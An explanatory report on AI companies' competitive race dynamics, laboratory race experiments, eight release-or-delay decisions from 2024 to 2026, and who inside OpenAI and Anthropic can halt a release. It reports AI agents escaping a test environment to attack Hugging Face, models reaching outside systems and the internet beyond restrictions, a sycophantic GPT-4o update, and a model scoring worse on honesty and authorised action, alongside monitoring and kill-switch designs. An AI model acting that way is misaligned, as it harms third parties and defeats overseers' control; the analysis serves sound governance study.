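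The prize and companies' failure to count all the danger they create multiply each other, so the share of the danger due to the prize depends on which is removed first. Taking away the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while taking it away after making companies count all the danger closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

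Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the contest's sensitivity to a head start so that racing companies would spend half their computing on capability research. His calculation therefore shows how sensitive the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether it is that sensitive. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no level of sensitivity reproduces the race. His common rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing, nearly stopping it.

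Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. If the audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing, the companies would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits themselves work.

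One company slowing down alone also achieves little in this model. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. Industry risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for everyone would bring. On these numbers, a unilateral decision to delay training, like Anthropic's, would do much more good if rivals followed.

### Races in the laboratory

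Two research teams have had players compete in similar races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game.

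The player who had gone further won 100 points. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and every Unsafe choice made a setback more likely. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when this maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe.

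Falling behind had a less certain effect. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' opening moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence that players copy a rival's risk-taking is therefore stronger than the evidence for the effect in the paper's title. Everyone in the experiment had a competitor, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one.

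Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, but not those of most other models.

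In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen gambler, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). The payoffs alone evidently don't force a trailing player to take more risks. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. A smaller model that Pham and colleagues tested separately recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the result of a move only 22% of the time.

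Both experiments made winning very valuable. A player who always chose Unsafe against a rival who did the same would earn 18 points from the rounds in an average nine-round game, while the prize for winning was more than five times that.

### Does arriving first pay?

The race models predict less danger when leading is worth less. When Gan halves the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, racing companies cut the share of computing they devote to research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

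Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), doubt that the first company to release a product always gains much. An early company can sign up customers who later find it costly to switch, and it can secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But a later company can build on the leader's research and enter the market with a better idea of what customers want and what regulators will allow. They cite business research arguing that the later company often does better, and they say their own warning about competition analyzes the more pessimistic cases.

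Anthropic's finances give some support to both views. Customers can switch providers easily, so a better model can bring in revenue quickly, but the company can lose it just as quickly to a rival's next model. Staying near the front therefore matters more than any single launch date. A lead may last longer if the new model also speeds up the company's own research.

Competition among AI companies may never produce a final winner, but Askell and colleagues point out that companies can keep hurrying just to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small. A company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. The leading American developers are close together, so the pressure on them could be considerable.

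### Would customers and recruits reward caution?

Optimists reply that caution can win business. If customers prefer safer products and good researchers prefer careful employers, a company that takes safety seriously will attract both, and its rivals will have to match it. Supporters call this a race to the top.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) partly supports this. It models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency can make the chatbot safer with its own data, or the provider can improve the underlying model and charge more for it.

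Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, and it ignores their losses. If doubling the safety data halves the accidents, then by his formulas five agencies selling moderately similar products would train on about 50% more of it than would maximise their joint profit. That is too much only for the industry, and people harmed by a chatbot might want even more.

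The provider, by contrast, may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but the provider negotiates a fee with each one separately and keeps only part of what they save. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it counts half the benefit when deciding how much to invest. The agencies would gain by paying jointly for a safer model, but they don't do this when each negotiates separately.

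Tsoy limits these results to lower-impact errors that become rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks. This limit matters for the race to the top because a travel agency will pay to stop a chatbot from embarrassing it in front of customers, but has little reason to pay to protect people who are not its customers.

Askell and colleagues add that buyers can't reward safety they can't assess. Airline passengers can't check the software that flies the plane, and buyers of complex AI systems are in much the same position. They can rely on a company's reputation instead, but a false reputation for safety would attract customers too, at least until something went wrong.

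Employees can see more than outsiders can. Askell and colleagues note that staff at technology companies have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build, and a company that needs scarce researchers can't easily ignore them. But the pressure employees exert is limited when they own shares that gain from a launch.

Microsoft warned in 2018 that people could use facial recognition to invade privacy or suppress political speech. Safeguards would cost money that companies might never recover from customers, so Microsoft asked governments to require them across the industry rather than leave them to the market.

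## What have AI companies done when revenue and review conflicted?

Between May 2024 and September 2026, AI companies made at least eight decisions in which outsiders can see both a commercial reason to release a model and a safety reason to wait. The developer itself made each decision, going ahead in four cases and holding back in the other four. Hardly any of the sources give a revenue figure for these decisions, so the evidence of commercial pressure is mostly launch dates and rivals' products.

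### Less time to test

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people told the Washington Post anonymously, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. The company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Testers then completed the tests in a week, despite complaints from employees.

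A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post a more favourable account. He had warned the company's leaders in April that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought a week had been enough, but said the timing had been "squeezed" and his team did not want to repeat it. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

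Both sides agree that the testing took a week, but they disagree about whether that was long enough. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, because a bad result would have meant launching a weaker product rather than cancelling the launch. But the team warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that studies the results and advises leaders, that the group would have little time to do so. The hurry therefore affected the people judging the evidence as well as those gathering it. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term dangers, resigned days after the launch and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

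OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Less than a year later, eight people, some of them staff and some outside testers, told the Financial Times that they were getting days for work that had once taken months, according to TechBriefly's summary, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Some had less than a week to test o3, released in April 2025. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and had found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. A one-week review would probably miss dangers that hard to find, unless testers had become much faster. The sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested less advanced versions than the ones it released, a problem that extra time alone would not fix.

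The sources blamed competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

One tester, METR, wrote publicly that it had "relatively little time" with o3, less than it was given with OpenAI's earlier o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. Short testing periods seem to have continued despite the bad publicity, since testers were still describing having days instead of weeks in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. But none of these reports identifies a danger in o3 that a longer review would have caught.

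### A launch without its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It still had not published the report by 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) described the omission in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for major new models, and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

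Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model. Google may have reviewed the model thoroughly and published late, but nobody outside the company could tell. A report published weeks after launch also comes too late for customers or outside experts who want to object before people start using the product. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also been weeks late with its report on Deep Research, a tool for compiling research.

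Of the early cases, this one has the best-documented dates, but Google's motive is much less clear. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure to be first than they used to be, though she was describing the industry and had no inside knowledge of Google's decision.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o despite a warning. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's standard tests looked good and that people liked the new version in a small A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users. But some of the experts who talk to each model before launch thought this one "felt" slightly off.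 OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good figures against a few people's impressions when it decided to launch.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

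This resembles the multitask problem, because the measurable result counted for more than the one that was hard to measure. The A/B tests were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI judged them using the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that it had added to the model's training signals. The tests were therefore bound to favour a model that had learned to please people, whether or not that was good for them.

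OpenAI does not mention revenue in its account, but a company that sells subscriptions has an obvious interest in users' approval, even though approval is not the same as sales. OpenAI is describing its own mistake, but its account is more credible than most of this kind because the company concedes that launching was "the wrong call". OpenAI had until then used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, but it promised to let deception, unreliability and similar faults block future launches, even when user metrics looked good.

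### Weights that nobody could recall

Three months later OpenAI postponed the release of a model whose weights it planned to publish. It had already delayed the release once, and this time its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave no new date. OpenAI faced competition from Chinese companies. DeepSeek had released cheap, capable open models in January, and Alibaba and Baidu had since taken the same approach, Silicon UK reported. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again because published weights "can't be pulled back".

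He did not mention a failed test, so outsiders don't know what the reviewers found. OpenAI may also have wanted to improve the product, since Aidan Clark, who led the work, said he wanted a model the team could be proud of "along every axis".

OpenAI ran demanding tests for the launch of the model, which it named gpt-oss. It says it deliberately retrained the model to see whether a malicious user could raise its abilities in biology or hacking to the "High" level. Outside experts reviewed the methods and results over several weeks. Some of this work may have begun before the July delay. The delay also probably cost OpenAI little revenue, since people could run the model on their own machines without paying it, but OpenAI risked losing developers to DeepSeek.

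### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more revenue when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 than OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2. Mythos was Anthropic's most capable model to date, and businesses would have paid for it. Anthropic's reviewers also had much firmer evidence of danger. The company announced that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, argues that OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it did not know what the model could do, while Anthropic restricted Mythos because it did know.

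Dario Amodei roughly estimated the effect of the decision in October 2026, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He wrote that Anthropic had models of this class in February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking, and that it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost.

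The four months from February to June probably overstate the delay, because any developer would have needed some of that time to test and prepare a new model. Amodei was also defending his company's record five days before it filed the prospectus for its share sale. The restriction gave defenders only a limited head start in repairing flaws. In October, about six months after defenders got access to Mythos, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was nearly as good at exploiting flaws.

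Sceptics think the restriction was good marketing. The AI critic Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that two months later it was selling a version with safeguards to anyone who could pay. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is less cynical. It accepts that Mythos probably was better at finding and exploiting flaws, and that a cautious launch was justified. It also says that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments, but that the resulting policies keep turning out to be good for business.

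The valuation is weak evidence of a marketing ploy, because investors would have welcomed such a capable model with or without a warning. Still, announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its abilities, and this publicity must have recovered part of the cost of waiting. Anthropic may also have had a practical reason to wait, since large models are expensive to run and the company was short of computing capacity in 2026. If the publicity and the shortage both made waiting cheaper, the Mythos decision is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do when waiting only lost it money. The company also never intended to wait long. By May it was racing to get the model ready for the market while preparing to sell its shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*.

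### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face after escaping the closed environment where the company was testing them. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its commercial products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The models in its research systems had apparently been running with weaker safeguards than the ones it sold.

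On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra's release over the model's possible "Critical" rating. It paused some of its work even though its own framework contained an argument against stopping alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the framework's argument that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards.

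Besides the two-week halt in reinforcement learning, OpenAI stopped models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and let each project restart only after checking it. A significant number of projects were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%. The pause took away valuable research time because OpenAI had come to rely on its models as researchers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported in early September that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

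OpenAI's rivals did not pause. Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as speeding up. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after somebody mistakenly left them connected to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares, had broadly similar accidents but reached opposite decisions, although Anthropic did delay training a new model in November.

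OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause. Heidecke and several other senior people in safety and ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Politicians were also asking questions. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to both companies about their security the day before OpenAI announced the Astra delay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

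OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. It had not published the original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

The second pause followed a much smaller accident than the attack on another company that had halted training in July. During training, an agent working on a search task got through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October, after which frontier training ran without a live internet connection.

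### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

While that pause was still in force, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who had taken over as head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of honesty and of whether it kept to what users had authorised.

Jain's explanation shows that the persistence customers would have paid for also made the model less safe. OpenAI wanted to cure earlier models of what developers call laziness, the habit of taking an easy way out of a long task, and it succeeded. But a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should stop and ask. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) quotes her as saying that there is a trade-off "for anything regarding safety and alignment".

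The timing was commercially awkward. The news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out the day before its annual developer conference, and Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model the same day (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*). The timing was more convenient politically. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). OpenAI had just apologised for its agents' intrusion into Australian government websites, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (Mother Jones, 2026) covers the cancellation alongside these events.

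The cancellation was a limited sacrifice for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so customers missed only an improvement to a new product. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks later.

Even so, OpenAI's decision differed sharply from the one it made in April 2025. In both cases, a model's behaviour had worsened while its usefulness or popularity had improved. In April 2025, OpenAI had no suitable test and trusted its users' ratings. The second time, it had tests for deception and acted on them, as it had promised after the sycophancy affair. Much else had changed in those 17 months, so the promise may not be why it acted differently.

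### What separates the launches from the delays?

| Decision | Outcome | Warning beforehand | Related public incident | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Launched | None reported | None known | Unnamed staff, company's reply |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Launched before its report | None reported | None known | Publication dates, company's reply |
| o3, April 2025 | Launched | None reported | None known | Unnamed testers, METR |
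| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Launched, then withdrawn | Some testers' unease | None known | Company's own account |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Delayed | None reported | None known | Executives' statements |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted | Attacks on major software | None known | Company's own account |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Delayed | Possible "Critical" rating | Hugging Face break-in | Company's own account |
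| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Dropped | Worse results on deception | Several break-ins | Company's head of safety systems |

None of the four models that went ahead is known to have failed a formal safety test first, and there is no public evidence that an executive read a bad result on any of them and overruled it. This may be because companies act on clear failures, but a hurried review, or one that lacks the relevant tests, also produces fewer of them. Commercial pressure seems to have affected these cases mainly by limiting how much time reviewers had.

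The type of harm also mattered. Mythos and Astra could help someone break into computers immediately, and the victims would know they had been attacked. A chatbot that flatters a lonely person may do as much harm in total, but more slowly and less noticeably. OpenAI had no launch test for that kind of harm until its users had experienced it.

Public incidents help explain OpenAI's behaviour in August and September 2026, but companies don't need one to act cautiously. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model and Anthropic restricted Mythos without one. In both cases the potential harm would have been hard to undo. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in a day, but it could never have withdrawn published weights, and Anthropic could not have repaired a hospital's computers after an attack. A company can more easily justify launching first and correcting later when correction is possible.

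A company that leads its competitors should also lose less by waiting, as the race models predict. Mythos fits this prediction, since Amodei says Anthropic was several months ahead. GPT-6.1 Astra may fit as well, because some observers thought OpenAI's models had overtaken Anthropic's by then. OpenAI's open-weight model does not fit, because the company was trying to catch up with DeepSeek.

Scrutiny is the hardest of these influences to isolate. By late September 2026 OpenAI faced Florida's lawsuit and an imminent Senate hearing on rogue AI, and California sued it in November. Another accident would have harmed the company more than it would have a year earlier, so s in the waiting rule had risen. But the models had also become more dangerous over the same months, which would have justified more caution even without scrutiny. All four launches came before May 2025 and three of the four delays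 came in 2026, but eight cases are too few to separate the effects of growing danger from those of growing scrutiny.

The delays were also short. Anthropic's lasted about four months at most, and OpenAI offered a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra within two months. The companies have sometimes given up weeks or months of sales for safety, but they have not yet had to decide whether to give up a year of sales.

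### The decisions that stay private

These eight decisions are known because someone had a reason to talk about them. Staff who think a launch was rushed may tell a journalist. Companies publicise delays that make them look responsible, especially when facing criticism. A developer that delays a launch by three weeks usually has no reason to announce it, and a rushed launch that goes well is unlikely to be reported.

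Anthropic had an early version of its first chatbot, Claude 1, in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but decided not to release it because it feared starting an arms race. It launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT was out. A delay like this can stay out of public view, and most people would not know about this one if Amodei had not since talked about it. NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* reports an interview in which he said the delay had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He may be right, but the earlier release never happened, and it might have failed.

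Uneven reporting can make AI companies look hastier or more cautious than they are. Suppose that developers made 100 release decisions, rushed 10 of them and quietly delayed 20. If outsiders learned of five rushed launches but only two delays, they would conclude that companies usually hurry. If companies advertised most of their delays and kept staff from talking, the same 100 decisions would make them look cautious. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026), which compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, argues that competition can leave ethical review in place on paper while taking away its influence, partly by leaving too little time for it. This is plausible, but the study relies on public documents and reported controversies, so it has the same reporting problem and can't show how often review worked normally.

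The length of a review is also a poor measure of its quality. A team that has prepared its tests and hired its evaluators in advance may learn more in a week than an unprepared team learns in a month. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through OpenAI's usual checks, but none of them measured sycophancy, so running them for longer would still have missed the problem. A year without incident after a launch does not prove that the review was sound either, because a launch with a 2% chance of causing a disaster will end well 49 times out of 50.

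A bad result could still have stopped the GPT-4o plan from going ahead unchanged, because there was a week of testing and a tested substitute was ready. The party invitations suggest that hardly anyone expected a bad result to change the plan.

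## Who inside a company can stop a release?

A bad test result stops a launch only if someone with the power to stop it acts on the result. An adviser can recommend waiting, but executives may ignore the advice. Someone with a power of delay can hold a release until they get an answer, and someone with a veto can block it for good. Both powers are forms of stop authority, the power to prevent or halt a deployment. Stop authority has little effect if somebody else can easily overrule or replace the people who hold it.

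### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only gives recommendations, and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Management answers to the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of part-time directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The committee's powers have had outside backing since October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety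 and security decisions.

Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see what its directors see. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, though the memorandum describes only the power to appoint them as "sole".

The nonprofit's board could overrule the committee by changing the committee's authority, as long as it notified California's attorney general in advance. In September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that had fought the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least one more director who sat only on the nonprofit's board within a year. With weeks left, OpenAI had not named one. The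 two directors it had added that July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter provided some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. The committee is not publicly known to have blocked a model permanently, and outsiders don't know what would happen if management resisted.

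The committee may also lack the means to find problems itself. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Part-time directors without staff have to rely on what managers tell them. The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore ask for its own reviewers.

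### What OpenAI's directors may consider

The attorneys general also limited what OpenAI's directors may consider on safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. On these issues, however, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

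Under the waiting rule, directors should ignore what delay costs the company and decide as society would. In the original invented example, that means waiting.

The provision is hard to apply. A director could sincerely argue that a delay would damage the mission, because a careless rival would take the lead or because revenue pays for safety research. Directors can then consider revenue after all, as part of an argument about humanity's interests. OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of "safety and security" or the contract that contains the approval right, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users would have counted as a safety matter or an ordinary product decision.

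Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan. By September 2026 the campaign rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with this provision, mainly because of the Hugging Face break-in. That rating seems premature, because the break-in shows that OpenAI's precautions were poor, but not that directors put shareholders' money ahead of safety. Evidence of that would have to come from the directors' reasons at the time, which are private. The attorney general is better placed than the public to learn those reasons, since members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the office twice a year and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes.

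### Halting a model at work

A committee of part-time directors cannot react to an AI agent that misbehaves over a weekend, so someone on duty must be able to stop it and know when to do so. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test that later led to the Hugging Face break-in, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". A week later the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests on 7 July.

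In August OpenAI introduced a rule for such cases. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors raising a concern. If the alert points to a serious breach, the teams responsible are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default after such an alert, whereas in June the test continued unless someone had a reason to stop it.

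OpenAI replayed the record of the July break-in through its new monitors and found that they would have raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay was an easy test, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

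OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central off switch that the company added for its research computers in November. Each research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with the Control Room system whether that job may continue. After someone orders a halt, the software stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to cope with the number of requests. If the system breaks down, every request is refused. Raj (2026) notes in *Stopped in 35 secs* that Control Room covers only research systems, and that OpenAI has other ways to take down the models it sells.

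OpenAI's kill switch takes 35 seconds to stop a job, counted from when someone decides to stop it. Under the August targets, an ambiguous alert could take about an hour to reach that decision, so deciding faster matters more than having a faster switch. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many jobs it has stopped this way, or any independent test of the system.

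Control Room also enforces a rule that any research job using AI agents must have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve a training run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes having several people who can refuse, but would add the board and ordinary technical staff so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

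According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and the company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". For the reviews before staff use and before release, OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. It does not promise that either will see every decision.

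### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's executives decide when to release a model. Under the October 2024 version of its safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on whether safeguards were sufficient. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer that year. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names both.

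Anthropic's directors have more freedom than OpenAI's to consider money. When Anthropic introduced its governance structure in 2023, it said directors could weigh the wider effects of deploying a particular system "alongside the financial interests of our stockholders". They may put safety first, but their duty does not require them to ignore the financial cost of waiting.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the company take the public's interests seriously. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board through a special class of shares.

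NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. The Trust also has no direct veto over a model. To stop a release that management wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to overrule management, or replace them with directors who would. That would be very hard to do in the last week before a launch. The Trust's influence comes earlier, through its choice of directors. It has used that power, for example to appoint the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but it is not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release. Anthropic said from the start that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

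The founders control most other votes. Anthropic has five classes of shares, only one of which was for sale to the public, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Another class consists of a single share held by a company belonging to seven of the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose, but gives its holders none of the profits. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that the public cannot outvote the founders. Each founder who remains has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven can decide.

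Shareholders can also override the Trust. Its original rules included provisions, which Anthropic called "failsafe", that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power, but the company's announcement gave no percentages. Based on the 2026 prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such matters through their own class of shares, and he says their votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

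There is a reasonable case for an override, since Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment, and trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or pursue their own aims. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive whose release the Trust might want to stop, is also one of the seven people whose votes could help overrule it. Employees, who would supply the other votes, have spent months building the model. The override is therefore weakest as a safeguard when management and staff agree with each other but disagree with the Trust.

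Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, agrees with supporters that the structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but objects that it concentrates authority in a small group. Investors who disagree with a release decision can sell their shares, but they cannot force a delayed launch or stop one they consider reckless.

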